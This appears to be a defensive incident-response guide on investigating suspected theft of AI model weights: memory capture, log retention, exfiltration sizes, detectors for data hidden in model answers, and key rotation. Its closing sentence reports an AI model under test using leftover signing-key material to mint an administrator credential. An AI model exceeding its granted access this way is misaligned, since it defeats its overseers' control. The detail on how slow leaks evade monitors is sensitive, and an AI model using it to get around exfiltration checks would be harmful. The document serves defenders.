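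The administrator therefore has to disable automatic repairs, GPU resets and the cleanup scripts that run when a job ends, as well as stop the scheduler from reusing a suspect server. Staff should be able to apply this hold with a single command that they have tested in advance. The hold is also worth applying to servers that failed in the days before the alert, in case the repair system has not reached them yet.

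All the GPUs in a training run regularly exchange results, so if investigators freeze one server, the others wait for it. After a time limit, often several minutes, the software usually treats the frozen server as failed and ends the whole job. That clears the GPU memory on every server in the run, including any the investigators have not yet examined.

Investigators can copy host memory without freezing the server if they accept some inconsistencies in the copy. If they also need the training job's GPU memory, the developer has to decide whether to stop the run, which would cost about $41,000 an hour in the illustrative cluster. Investigators should copy the host memory of all the chosen servers before anyone stops the run. Raising the time limit would help, but many jobs read it only when they start, so the developer should set a generous limit beforehand.

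### Confidential computing

Investigators may be able to recover model weights from memory even when the stored files are encrypted, because a program has to decrypt the weights before using them. In *Achieving Zen*, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026) recovered both the weights and the code needed to run them from memory images of 21 models, including Llama 3. Their method assumes that the hardware does not encrypt the memory.

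With confidential computing, the processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a physical server) so that even the server's operator cannot read it. Some recent GPUs protect their memory too. An intruder who controls only the physical server would then have great difficulty reaching the weights. But an investigator working from the server or its network card also gets unreadable data for the protected areas, and the cloud provider cannot help.

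An intruder with an account inside the virtual machine can still read the weights, so investigators have to look there as well. The developer needs to include a memory-capture program in the virtual machine before it starts, because adding one later may be impossible if the system accepts only approved software. The program must also have strict access controls, since anyone who can run it can copy the whole memory. Without the program, investigators have to rely on storage, key and network logs from outside the protected machine.

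### Choosing 64 servers

Copying 2 TB of host memory from each of the 2,048 servers in the illustrative cluster would produce about 4.1 petabytes (PB) of data and take about 5.7 hours at an assumed total speed of 200 GB per second. If every server sent its data at once, each would get less than 0.1 GB per second, and each image would take the full 5.7 hours while the memory kept changing. Copying 64 servers at a time would reduce this to about 11 minutes per image, but copying of the last group would not start for more than five hours.

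A sample of 64 servers produces 128 TB of host memory and takes about 11 minutes, if each server can send just over 3 GB per second. Their GPU memory would add up to 98 TB. Before choosing the sample, investigators can collect process lists, connections and recent logs from every server. At 100 MB each, that comes to only about 205 GB for the cluster. They could then divide the sample like this:

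| Servers | How to choose them |
|---|---|
| 8 | Named in the alert, or with unexplained outbound traffic |
| 16 | Used by the suspect account in the past 30 days |
| 8 | In contact with the same unfamiliar addresses |
| 16 | Reachable from the first groups with the same passwords or keys |
| 16 | Picked at random from the remaining 2,000 |

If one group has too few servers to fill its places, randomly chosen servers take the rest. If the first group has more than eight servers, the sample should grow beyond the initial 64. The random servers also help investigators learn what is normal. A strange program that appears in all 64 images may be part of the standard installation, although the intruder could also have altered the installation itself.

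The sample could easily miss an intruder who left traces on only a few servers. If ten of the remaining 2,000 servers held traces, the 16 random picks would have only about an 8 percent chance of including one. With traces on 100 servers, the chance rises to 56 percent. If investigators instead chose all 64 servers at random from the whole cluster, the chance would be 27 percent with ten affected servers and 96 percent with 100, but the sample could leave out the machines already under suspicion. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of ten affected servers, investigators would need to copy about 530 randomly chosen servers, which would take about an hour and a half and produce 1.06 PB of data.

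These figures hold only if the traces are still in memory and someone recognizes them. A server that restarted last week may have none left. The intruder may also have taken the weights from an inference or storage server, which a sample of training servers does not include.

### Custody and the danger in the images

The capture program should calculate a hash while it writes each image, to avoid reading 128 TB again. The hash shows only whether the image has changed since it was written. Nobody can check the image by repeating the capture, because the server's memory will have changed. The record therefore also needs the exact program version, the commands, the start and end times, any errors and the difference between the server's clock and the correct time. Brezinski and Killalea recommend notes detailed enough that an investigator could testify from them years later. They also advise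 signing the evidence digitally and including shipping numbers in the chain of custody.

The evidence can itself expose the model. One inference server may hold a complete 1 TB copy of the rounded weights, and the recovery experiments show that a memory image can yield a working model. How much the images of training servers expose depends on how the run divides the model. If each server holds a different share of equal size, 64 servers contain a thirty-second of the training state, or about 0.9 TB of the 28 TB. If groups of servers hold duplicate copies, those 64 servers could contain all the weights. The images may also include passwords, encryption keys and users' conversations.

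The images therefore need at least the same protection as the original checkpoints. Investigators should save them to separate storage with its own accounts, because the intruder may still be able to read the training storage. They can encrypt each image with a new key and keep that key outside the company's regular key-management service. The connection to this storage should stay inside the company's network so that the outbound block remains in place. Outside experts can examine the images on the company's premises, on machines with no internet access. If they need to take something away, a list of processes or a short extract is much safer than a full image. Once the legal need to keep the evidence ends, the company should delete every copy and record the deletion.

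## Working out whether the weights left, and how much

Memory images show what was on a server when investigators copied it. To find out what happened in the weeks before, they need records from the storage system, the scheduler, the key-management service and the network. Administrators often leave logging turned off for the most useful of these records, and others expire within minutes or weeks. So for each of the four questions, investigators have to establish what the surviving records show and whether they would have shown a theft.

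### Who read the weights

Many training clusters keep their checkpoints on Lustre, an open-source parallel file system, or on IBM Storage Scale, a commercial one formerly called Spectrum Scale. Lustre can keep a change log, in which each entry gives the time, the file, the user account and the network address of the machine. According to Lustre's operations manual, the log starts only when an administrator registers a reader for it, usually a monitoring program. Even then it omits file opens by default, so it records the deletion of a checkpoint but not someone only reading it. Recording opens means that reading a file also causes a write, which can slow the system.

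Lustre's log of file opens can miss reads even when an administrator has turned it on. Lustre writes one entry when an account opens a file and no more until that account closes it. If the training job already has a piece of the checkpoint open, a second read by the same account leaves no new entry. Administrators can also exempt machines such as backup servers from the log, so investigators need the list of exemptions.

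An open record doesn't show how much of the file someone read. Lustre's job statistics count the bytes each job reads, but they too are off by default, and Lustre drops a job's figures after ten idle minutes. In the Sunday-morning example, the read could have ended by 03:10, and the count would then have been gone by 03:20, fifteen minutes before the engineer declared an incident. The figures are useful only if a monitoring program saves them continuously.

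Storage Scale's audit log is off by default but more complete once enabled. IBM's *File audit logging events' descriptions* lists opening a file for reading among the recorded events, and *Introduction to file audit logging* says the log captures even access by the root user, which has full administrator rights. IBM's *mmaudit command*, which describes an older release, gives a default retention of 365 days. WEKA, which makes another parallel file system, also leaves auditing off by default.

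Without an audit log, investigators can look at each file's access time, but Linux doesn't update it on every read by default. According to a copy of an older Red Hat guide on Linuxtopia, the default rule, relatime, writes a new access time only if the file has changed since the last one or the last one is more than a day old. A patch from Simmons, in *llite*, makes Lustre follow the same rule. IBM's *atime values* lists relatime as one of three settings. The other two allow normal updates or prevent them.

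If a legitimate job reads a piece at 01:00 on Sunday and the system updates the access time, a thief's read at 03:00 leaves that time unchanged. Access times are more useful for ruling reads out. If an unchanged file has an access time of noon on Friday, and relatime was in force, then nobody read it in the normal way after noon on Saturday, because that would have updated the access time. An administrator can set the access time to any value, but doing so updates the file's change time, which is harder to falsify. Investigators should save all these times before hashing the 2,048 pieces, since hashing reads the files and can overwrite their access times.

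Read logs for checkpoints in object storage can be excellent, but only if the developer turned them on. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, doesn't log reads from its S3 storage by default and charges extra for it. AWS's *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear in my CloudTrail Event* explains that reads don't appear in the console's event history even when logging is on. An investigator who looks only there could wrongly conclude that there were none. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says that the equivalent logs are off by default for every service except its BigQuery database, because they can grow very large.

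Scheduler records can connect a read to a job, but they may not last. Slurm, a common scheduler, keeps finished jobs in memory for only five minutes by default, and the administrator must set up an accounting database to keep a longer history. A matching job does not prove that the read was legitimate, since an intruder can submit jobs too. Someone who logs in to a server directly may leave no job record.

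Key-management logs are the main exception to the pattern of logs being off by default. AWS logs every successful decrypt request automatically. The sample entry in AWS's *Decrypt* identifies the key and the request but does not contain the decrypted result. A request for the key from an account with no reason to load the model is strong evidence of access.

However, the number of key requests does not show how many files someone read, because many S3 customers use a feature that reuses one key for a whole bucket (S3's term for a storage folder) for a limited time. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* says that this can cut the cost of key requests by up to 99 percent. With the feature on, the log records the bucket instead of the file, and later reads with the same temporary key produce no entry. AWS still makes at least one request for each requester, so the log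 can reveal a new account more reliably than extra reads by a familiar one.

### Whether someone gathered them

Lustre's change log is better suited to this question, because it records new, renamed and deleted files by default once someone has registered a reader. Investigators look for large files that an unusual account created soon after the suspicious read. The log doesn't record file sizes, so they also check free space and each account's storage use. A new 1 TB file takes up more than 3 percent of a server's 30 TB local disk, but only 0.002 percent of a 50 PB shared file system, which is too little to notice on a graph.

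Cloud storage services usually class writing a file with reading one, so their default settings don't log writes either. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* lists new buckets and changes to a bucket's permissions under a separate administrator log. Cado Security, a company that makes investigation software, says that Google keeps this log for 400 days and that customers can't shorten the period. Investigators should search it early. Google Cloud writes no audit entries for resources open to everyone, so if somebody made a bucket public, the permission change may be the only record.

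Scheduler records can reveal a job that converted or compressed the weights, and a memory image may show the job itself. If investigators find no trace of such a job, the weights may still have left, since the thief may not have converted or compressed them first.

### Whether they left

Flow records are the best evidence that data left, but cloud providers generally don't keep them unless the customer turns them on, and storage costs give customers a reason to delete them after days or weeks. Many routers also record only a sample, such as one packet in every 1,000, but that is enough to estimate the size of a large transfer. Sending 1 TB takes about 670 million packets of 1,500 bytes, so the sample would contain about 670,000, which gives the total to within half a percent. Packet headers and resent packets add a few percent, so a 1 TB file might appear as 1.03 TB or more.

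A copy between two customers of the same cloud provider may never cross the developer's network. Investigators then depend on the storage logs and the bill. Providers charge for most data that leaves their network, so the bill shows the volume even if nobody kept flow records. It usually lists daily or hourly totals by service and region, but not the destination. At an assumed $0.09 per GB, 4 TB would add $360, which a frontier developer would not notice without looking for it. A developer with its own data center can ask its internet carrier for similar totals.

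The transfer time depends on the speed of the connection. A 4 TB copy is 32 trillion bits, so it takes 32,000 seconds at one billion bits per second (1 Gbit/s). The same calculation gives the times for the other sizes in the illustrative cluster.

| Copy | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Average speed if spread over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits each, 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 3.1 Mbit/s |
| Weights at 2 bytes each, 4 TB | 8.9 hours | 12.3 Mbit/s |
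| Full training checkpoint, 28 TB | 2.6 days | 86.4 Mbit/s |

A transfer at 12.3 Mbit/s uses only about as much capacity as two or three high-definition video streams, so investigators add up the traffic to each destination over the whole period of the intrusion.

Flow records often don't cover the whole intrusion. Suppose the intruder entered 40 days ago and the records go back only 14 days. In the 26 days without records, a steady transfer at 12.3 Mbit/s would move 3.5 TB, enough for three complete 4-bit copies of the weights. The total could be higher, because the transfer could have been faster. The gap may also be longer than 26 days, because the entry date is only the earliest trace that investigators have found.

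Bills and carrier totals can put an upper limit on how much data left. If the training network sent only 200 GB to the outside in those 26 days, a 1 TB copy did not leave over that connection. The same method fails on a network that serves users. An inference network that sends out 10 TB a day would send 260 TB in 26 days, and 3.5 TB is 1.3 percent of that, probably less than the normal variation in traffic.

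### How small a stolen copy can be

A thief who is willing to retrain the model afterwards can accept more damage from compression, and so can make a smaller copy than rounding the weights to 4 bits would give. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far this goes by compressing two small open models, restoring them to full size and training them briefly to repair the damage. They then tested the restored models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

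| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score | Uncompressed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 48.5 | 70.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight, while the larger one lost 22 points at 1.52 bits. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the smaller model received one billion tokens of repair training and the larger one 50 million. Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. They base this on how closely the restored weights match the originals, and did not fully test whether the restored model still works. The abstract's claim of 16 to 100 times compression "with minimal trade-offs" is therefore well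 supported only at its lower end, and only for a small model.

If the model in the illustrative cluster tolerated compression to 1.15 bits per weight, a copy would be about 290 GB. Nobody has publicly shown that a model of 2 trillion parameters does, but investigators should not treat 1 TB as the minimum size of a theft. A flow of 300 GB to an unfamiliar address needs an explanation. The 200 GB total in the earlier example would still rule out a 290 GB copy, but not the 25 GB copy that 0.1 bits per weight implies, although the evidence that such a copy would work is weak.

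Lowering an alarm's threshold to 25 GB everywhere would produce constant false alarms, since datasets and software packages can easily be that large. It would be better to let machines that can read the weights contact only a short list of outside addresses, so that even a few gigabytes sent elsewhere would be unusual. Heavy compression also requires a lot of computation. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out the computation needed to run it on the victim's servers, where the defender might notice it. Investigators should therefore also look for unexplained GPU and processor use.

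### Leaks through the model's answers

An inference server has to send answers to users, and an intruder who controls it could hide data in them. The flow records would show ordinary traffic to ordinary customers. Brown and colleagues estimated how long such a theft would take for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters if the intruder also controlled up to 200,000 user accounts. For a text-only service, their formula gives 6,000 days for a full copy and about 188 days for one compressed 32-fold. At their assumed 0.1 percent chance of detection each day, the developer would almost certainly catch the longer theft but would have only a 17 percent chance of catching the shorter one. Compressing the weights 32-fold leaves 0.5 bits per weight, and at a similar level the smaller Qwen2 model lost eight points.

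A developer can test for such leaks by repeating its own calculations. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers derived from a starting value called a seed. A trusted server with the same prompt and seed can work out which token the first server should have picked. The two servers occasionally disagree even when nothing has leaked, because different chips and software round numbers slightly differently.

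Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues built a detector on this principle and tested it with 500 prompts on models of 3 to 30 billion parameters (*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, 2025). They calculated that, on the largest model, the detector would limit hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of what an intruder could otherwise send. Stealing a 1 TB model through 1 TB of answers a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The trusted server can check a whole answer in one pass, which takes less computation than generating it.

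The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent, but its introduction gives 10⁻² percent, which is 100 times lower. If the rate applies to each token, a 500-token answer would contain an average of five false alarms at 1 percent and 0.05 at the lower rate. Even the lower rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms in a million such answers, so a developer can't treat every flagged token as an incident.

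Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, used Rinberg and colleagues' earlier detector as a simple alarm that went off at the first token it labeled dangerous. The alarm flagged between 98 and 100 percent of harmless sequences of 250 answers. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed using the detector this way, and had left developers to decide how to combine results from many tokens.

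The newer method combines evidence from many answers in a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, the method can raise the score if the mismatches look worse than in normal traffic, or lower it if they don't. In harmless traffic the score does not grow on average, so the chance that it reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5 percent, no matter how long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5 percent for errors in measuring normal traffic brings the total limit to 1 percent.

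Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on four models, with 1,000 simulated sequences for each. It raised no alarms on harmless traffic. When the attacker did not know the seeds, it raised an alarm every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. An attacker who knew the seeds and leaked data slowly was much harder to catch. The method caught every sequence that leaked 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B, after a median of 85 answers, but it caught none within 250 answers on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits per token.

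A leak that slow matters less for weights than for passwords and keys, which are tiny. At 0.030 bits per token, leaking 1 TB would take more than 260 trillion tokens. A server producing 10,000 tokens per second would need over 800 years to generate them, but a thousand such servers would need only about ten months. The calculation is therefore less reassuring the more inference servers the intruder controls.

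Investigators can also run these tests on saved answers, provided the developer kept the prompts, answers, seeds, settings and exact model version. These records should come from a system separate from the inference server, because otherwise the intruder could have altered them. To measure the normal rate of mismatches, the developer also needs harmless traffic from the same model, software and mix of users, preferably from before the intrusion. With a false-alarm limit of 1 percent for each server, testing 500 servers could produce an average of up to five false alarms. A single alarm would therefore justify a closer look at that server but would not confirm a theft. If the test finds nothing, investigators should state the slowest leak it could have detected.

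### Whether the copy is usable

If the storage log shows that the suspect account opened 1,900 of the 2,048 pieces of the weights, the copy is missing about 7 percent of them and might not run. But whoever took them could have read the rest through a second account or before the log began, so the count is reliable only if the log covers every account over the whole period.

Whether the files were still encrypted depends on where they came from. When an authorized account reads a file that S3 has encrypted, Amazon's servers decrypt it before sending it, so an intruder using that account receives readable weights. If the intruder copied the underlying disk, or files the developer encrypted before upload, the copy is still encrypted, and investigators search the key-management log for a decrypt request from any account the intruder controlled. AWS records a refused request from another account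 only in that account's log, so investigators should also ask for the logs of other accounts from which the intruder might have tried to use the key.

### Preserving the records

Investigators start with the records that expire first, as they do with the evidence on the servers. They also need to know who could have changed each record.

| Record | How long it usually lasts | How to preserve it | What an administrator could change |
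|---|---|---|---|
| Lustre job statistics | 10 idle minutes, if on | Export them immediately, then turn off automatic cleanup | Clear the counts |
| Scheduler history | 5 minutes in Slurm's memory; longer in a database | Copy the database and the scheduler's own logs | Edit or delete entries |
| Lustre change log | Until all registered readers have cleared it | Stop the readers from clearing entries and export the log | Clear entries or narrow the list of events |
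| Flow records | Often days or weeks, if on | Suspend deletion and copy them to separate storage | Turn off collection or delete files |
| Object-storage reads | 30 days by default at Google; at AWS, as long as the developer keeps the files; both only if on | Extend retention and copy them to another account | Turn off logging or redirect it |
| AWS decrypt requests | 90 days in the event history | Export the history and any longer-term logs | Stop future long-term logging |
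| Storage Scale audit log | 365 days, if on | Extend the expiry dates and copy the finished files | Shorten the expiry dates or turn off auditing |
| Cloud bills | Usually a year or more | Download the most detailed usage report | Delete local copies, but not the provider's original |

Some steps meant to preserve records can destroy them. Removing a registered reader from Lustre's change log also clears that reader's entries, which can delete them permanently. IBM says that in several Storage Scale releases from 5.1.0.0 to 5.2.0.1, compressing an audit file while the system is still writing to it can damage the file beyond recovery. Turning off automatic cleanup of Lustre's job statistics eventually fills the servers' memory, so a program should save and clear them regularly. Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* gives 3,650 days as the longest retention period a customer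 can set. AWS's event history has a fixed limit of 90 days, after which AWS says entries disappear.

Intruders who turn off logging often leave a trace. If someone excludes key requests from an AWS log, the log records that change, but the missing requests can't be recovered from it. IBM's *Disabling file audit logging on a file system* says that the system log records when someone disables auditing, and that the old audit files remain. IBM's *Requirements, limitations, and support for file audit logging* describes those files as protected from tampering, but the system does not audit activity inside the folder that holds them. The root user can also change their expiry dates, so these files too need a copy elsewhere.

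Investigators can also compare records that different people control. If the storage log shows no large read but the network equipment recorded 4 TB moving from storage to one server, someone may have altered the log or turned it off. Agreement between two records is weak evidence that they are accurate if the same administrator account could have edited both.

### The key that Storm-0558 stole

Even a company with large security teams can confirm a theft without ever learning how it happened. In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to create login tokens that Microsoft's servers accepted as real, and read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The US State Department discovered the intrusion that June using a type of mailbox log that Microsoft charged extra for at the time.

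In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation. It said that a program had crashed in 2021, that the saved copy of the program's memory had contained the key, and that the group had later taken this copy through an engineer's account. Microsoft acknowledged that it no longer had logs showing this theft. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts, reported in 2024 that Microsoft had found no saved memory containing the key and did not know how or when the group had obtained it. Microsoft corrected its explanation in March 2024, and the board criticized it for waiting so long.

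The theft was never in doubt, because the thieves used the key on Microsoft's own servers. A thief who runs stolen weights on private machines creates no such evidence. The developer may then be unable to tell how the weights left or prove that they did, and can be tempted to present a plausible account as a finding.

### Grading the conclusion

"No evidence of theft" can mean that investigators searched complete records and found nothing, or that there were hardly any records to search. How much the absence of evidence proves depends on the chance that a theft would have left some. If *p* is the probability of theft before the search, and *d* is the chance that the search would have found a real theft, then the probability of theft after finding nothing is

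*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*].

Suppose investigators start with a 30 percent probability that the weights were stolen, then search the flow records and find nothing. In the 40-day example, the records cover 14 days. If a theft was equally likely on any day and the records would reveal any theft on the days they cover, *d* is 14/40, or 35 percent, and the probability falls only to 22 percent. If the records would have caught 95 percent of thefts, it falls to 2 percent. The starting figure is a judgment, but the calculation shows how little a search of incomplete records changes it.

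A developer can use fixed grades so that lawyers, executives and government officials understand the same thing by each phrase. This scale is illustrative.

| Grade | What the company can say | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "We found no evidence of theft" | A search of the surviving records, with the gaps listed |
| 2 | "We found no sign of theft between these dates or by this route" | Complete records for that period or route, beyond the intruder's control |
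| 3 | "Theft is unlikely" | Independent records for nearly the whole intrusion, with remaining gaps too small for a usable copy |
| 4 | "We have evidence that no theft took place" | The same for every route and the whole intrusion, plus a test showing that the records would reveal a copy |

For the test, the developer can send a 1 TB file of random numbers from the cluster to an outside address it owns, then check which records show the transfer. It should do this after closing the intruder's access, or during an exercise. Grade 4 also has to cover the archives, inference servers and contractors that hold other copies, as well as anyone who could have carried a drive out.

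Fireworks AI's first notice to customers, which a later notice replaced, reads like a grade 1 statement. In the 40-day example, the developer could claim grade 2 for the last 14 days but only grade 1 for the whole intrusion. If carrier totals showed that only 200 GB left the training network in the first 26 days, the developer could claim grade 3 for that network. The case would remain a suspected theft unless similar records covered every other system the intruder could reach.

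## Cutting access, replacing keys and pausing training

A developer has to decide on containment, meaning action that stops an intruder's access or limits further loss, before the evidence is complete. Investigators may need days to work out whether the weights were taken, and a thief may finish copying them within minutes. The table lists the main options from cheapest to most expensive.

| Option | What it protects | Evidence it can destroy | What the intruder may notice |
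|---|---|---|---|
| Watch quietly | Nothing | None directly, but the intruder has time to delete some | Nothing, if responders are careful |
| Throttle outbound traffic | Whatever has not yet left, for a time | Almost none | A slow connection, which could look like congestion |
| Revoke chosen accounts | Systems that only those accounts could reach | Memory of programs that end when they lose access | Somebody has found those accounts |
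| Isolate the checkpoint store | Every checkpoint on it | Memory of jobs that crash without it | The developer is protecting the weights |
| Pause the run | Better checkpoints that the run would have produced, and the run itself from sabotage | GPU memory on every server in the run | A stopped job, which could look like a fault |
| Shut the cluster | Everything that only the cluster holds | All host and GPU memory | The developer is responding to an intrusion |

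A developer can block the suspect machines in the first hour, but blocking its inference servers would cut off its users. It can instead limit how fast those servers can send data. With a limit of 10 Mbit/s, copying out 1 TB would take more than nine days, compared with 13 minutes at 10 Gbit/s.

The limit has to apply to the cluster as a whole. If each of the 2,048 servers in the illustrative cluster could send 10 Mbit/s, together they could send 1 TB in under seven minutes. Rinberg and colleagues describe a similar theft, in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can intervene. Responders have a chance to stop a leak that takes days or weeks, and if it takes years, the model may no longer be valuable by the time the theft is complete.

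Isolating the checkpoint store cuts off everyone, including the training job. The job can continue from memory if its training data is stored elsewhere, but it can't save its progress or recover from a failure. If failures occur at random about every three hours, as in the run of similar size that Stoyanov and colleagues cite, the job has a 14 percent chance of running for six hours without a failure. Isolation therefore soon pauses training unless the developer gives the job a clean place to save new checkpoints.

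Shutting down the cluster is rarely the best choice, because it erases data in memory that investigators need and leaves copies of the weights exposed in archives and on inference servers. A shutdown makes sense if an intruder is destroying data and responders have no other way to stop the destruction.

### Watching first or cutting at once

Guidance on skilled intruders often advises responders not to react too early. CISA's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), written jointly by the cybersecurity authorities of five countries, lists blocking the intruder's servers and resetting passwords too early among common mistakes. An intruder can easily switch to new servers, and the defenders then lose sight of the activity. Resetting passwords may not keep the intruder out, because they probably have several stolen passwords and may be able to create new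 accounts or forge login tickets. An intruder who realizes that the victim is responding may also hide evidence or do more damage.

Investigators followed this approach after a breach at the US Postal Service. According to Route Fifty's *5 mistakes to avoid after a cybersecurity breach* (2017), they were still keeping their countermeasures secret weeks later because the FBI had judged the intruders sophisticated.

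A breach at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, shows how removing access one piece at a time can leave an intruder with another way in. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, reports that Cloudflare's security team received an alert at 16:00 on November 23 and disabled a compromised service account 35 minutes later. At 17:23 the team disabled a second account, which the intruder had created. But the intruder had also installed a remote-control program, which the team didn't remove until 11:59 the next morning. The last known intruder activity was at 10:44 that morning, more than 18 hours after the team disabled the first account.

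The case for watching intruders before cutting their access is strongest when the loss grows gradually. If spies have been reading a company's email for months, watching for another day exposes only one more day of email. But a copy of model weights is of little use until it is nearly complete, so the last part of the transfer matters far more than the first.

Suppose a thief is sending out a 1 TB copy of the weights at 1 Gbit/s, and responders notice when 60 percent has left. The rest will take another 53 minutes, so if responders watch for another hour, the thief gets the full copy. Cutting the connection immediately may leave the thief with a model that doesn't run. If the files were customer records, cutting it would protect only the remaining 40 percent.

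Responders can't be sure that the thief lacks the remaining 40 percent, because the thief may have sent it earlier or by another route. The thief may also try again. Weights change slowly late in training, so pieces of a checkpoint saved a few hours later might be close enough to complete the copy. Responders should therefore isolate the checkpoint store as well as cut the connection.

Even if a complete copy of the weights has already left, cutting the connection helps protect newer checkpoints, though it can't bring the copy back. Leaving the connection open and watching might reveal where the copy went, but responders can also study the intruder's activity with a block in place.

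The two approaches are easier to reconcile if responders handle outbound traffic and the intruder's accounts separately. They can block outbound traffic and isolate the weight storage immediately, then spend a day or two finding every account and program the intruder controls before removing them all at the same time. Meanwhile, they can restrict what the known accounts may do, as CISA and its partners suggest when responders don't want to alert an intruder. Blocking traffic may still alert the intruder, but protecting the weights is usually more important than keeping the response secret.

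### Which credentials to replace first

CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* gives US government agencies a procedure for removing intruders who entered their networks through SolarWinds' monitoring software. Agencies are told to complete the steps in a fixed order. They first disconnect the network from the internet and reset the master account of the login system. They then remove known malware, check the firmware of network devices and rebuild compromised machines. After that, they replace the remaining passwords and keys, revoke cloud login tokens, restart every machine and check the work before reconnecting the network.

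The login (identity) system comes early because other systems rely on it to decide who may do what. Microsoft's *Recovering from systemic identity compromise* explains that attackers who administer it can create accounts and change permissions. If a developer replaced its storage keys first, such an intruder could create an account with permission to use the new keys. Rebuilding machines comes before the general replacement of passwords because an intruder who still controls a machine can read any new credential put on it.

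Some credentials need replacing more than once. Microsoft's Active Directory, a common identity system, uses an account called krbtgt to encrypt and sign login tickets. The system stores two passwords for this account, so an administrator has to reset the password twice to remove a stolen one. The first reset must reach every login server before the second begins.

For the illustrative cluster, the order could be:

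1. Administrators work from clean laptops, using the emergency accounts whose credentials the company keeps offline.
2. They replace the keys that sign login tokens and make every system reject tokens signed with the old keys.
3. They delete accounts, permissions and login devices that nobody can explain, then reset the administrators' own credentials.
4. They rebuild the scheduler and the servers that install software, because these machines can run programs across the whole cluster.
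5. They replace service-account credentials, remote-login keys and the passwords of the management controllers, rebuilding each affected machine first.
6. They replace the encryption keys for the checkpoints.
7. They replace the credentials of other employees, contractors and outside services.
8. They try the old credentials and confirm that every system refuses them.

Step 2 can fail if a system keeps a temporary record of tokens it has already accepted. When Microsoft shut out Storm-0558 in June 2023, it invalidated the stolen signing key and cleared such records from other systems, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group almost immediately began trying to trick users into revealing their passwords, which Microsoft took as a sign that the forged tokens no longer worked.

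### Re-wrapping and re-encrypting

One way to replace a checkpoint's encryption keys is to re-wrap the data key, which encrypts the file. The key-management service decrypts the data key with the old master key and encrypts it again with a new master key. This changes a few dozen bytes and leaves the checkpoint untouched.

To re-encrypt the checkpoint, a server creates a new data key, then reads and rewrites the whole file. In the illustrative cluster, a 28 TB checkpoint would take a little over two minutes at 200 GB per second, and an archive of 350 checkpoints would take nearly 14 hours. The developer also has to delete the old files, including backups, or an intruder with the old data key can still read them.

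How much either method helps depends on what the intruder already has. The table assumes that the developer also disables the old master key.

| What the intruder has | Does re-wrapping help? | Does re-encrypting help? |
|---|---|---|
| An account that may load the weights | No, unless the developer also removes the permission | No, unless the developer also removes the permission |
| An encrypted copy, but not the data key | Yes | Yes |
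| The data key and access to the stored files, but no copy | No | Yes |
| An encrypted copy and the data key | No | No |
| A readable copy | No | No |

An intruder who read the weights through an authorized account probably received them already decrypted, so the last row may well apply. In that case, replacing keys protects only future checkpoints and whatever the intruder has not yet copied. This is still worthwhile, and OpenAI began rekeying isolated checkpoints after its July 2026 incident. But a company should not claim that new keys make a stolen copy useless.

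The word "rotation" is also confusing, because a cloud service's standard rotation function does less than either method. According to Google Cloud's *Key rotation*, rotation creates a new version of the master key but does not re-encrypt existing data or disable the old version. Old versions stay active so that they can still decrypt older data keys (Google Cloud, *CMEK key rotation*). AWS also keeps the old key material. It advises against rotating its master keys unless regulations or similar rules require it, and warns that rotation does not help if someone has stolen a data key. To change the key of a file in AWS's S3 storage, the developer has to read the file and write it again.

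Google Cloud advises customers to disable a suspect key version as soon as possible. But the training run may still need that version to load its last checkpoint, and investigators may need it to read preserved evidence. A developer can disable the version immediately, then briefly re-enable it to re-encrypt the data on a clean machine. The developer should destroy the old version only after checking that nothing depends on it.

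### How one missed key undoes the work

In November 2023 an intruder got into Cloudflare's systems with credentials that the company should have replaced a month earlier. An October breach at Okta, which provides login services, had exposed thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Staff replaced almost all of them but left out one access token and three service accounts because they mistakenly believed nobody used them. The intruder used these to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug database and source code, and read about the company's response to the Okta breach.

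Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems for signs of the intruder, and reinstalled and restarted every machine in its global network. The main effort lasted until January 5. According to Prince and colleagues, the intruder had gathered 76 collections of source code on one server. Cloudflare could not confirm that the intruder had taken them, so it treated them as stolen and replaced any passwords and keys inside them.

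In 2016, Microsoft created the key that Storm-0558 later used. It planned to retire the key in March 2021, but the key still worked in 2023. Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether after the process contributed to a major outage. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the company had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an AI model under test at OpenAI used leftover signing-key material to create a new administrator credential.

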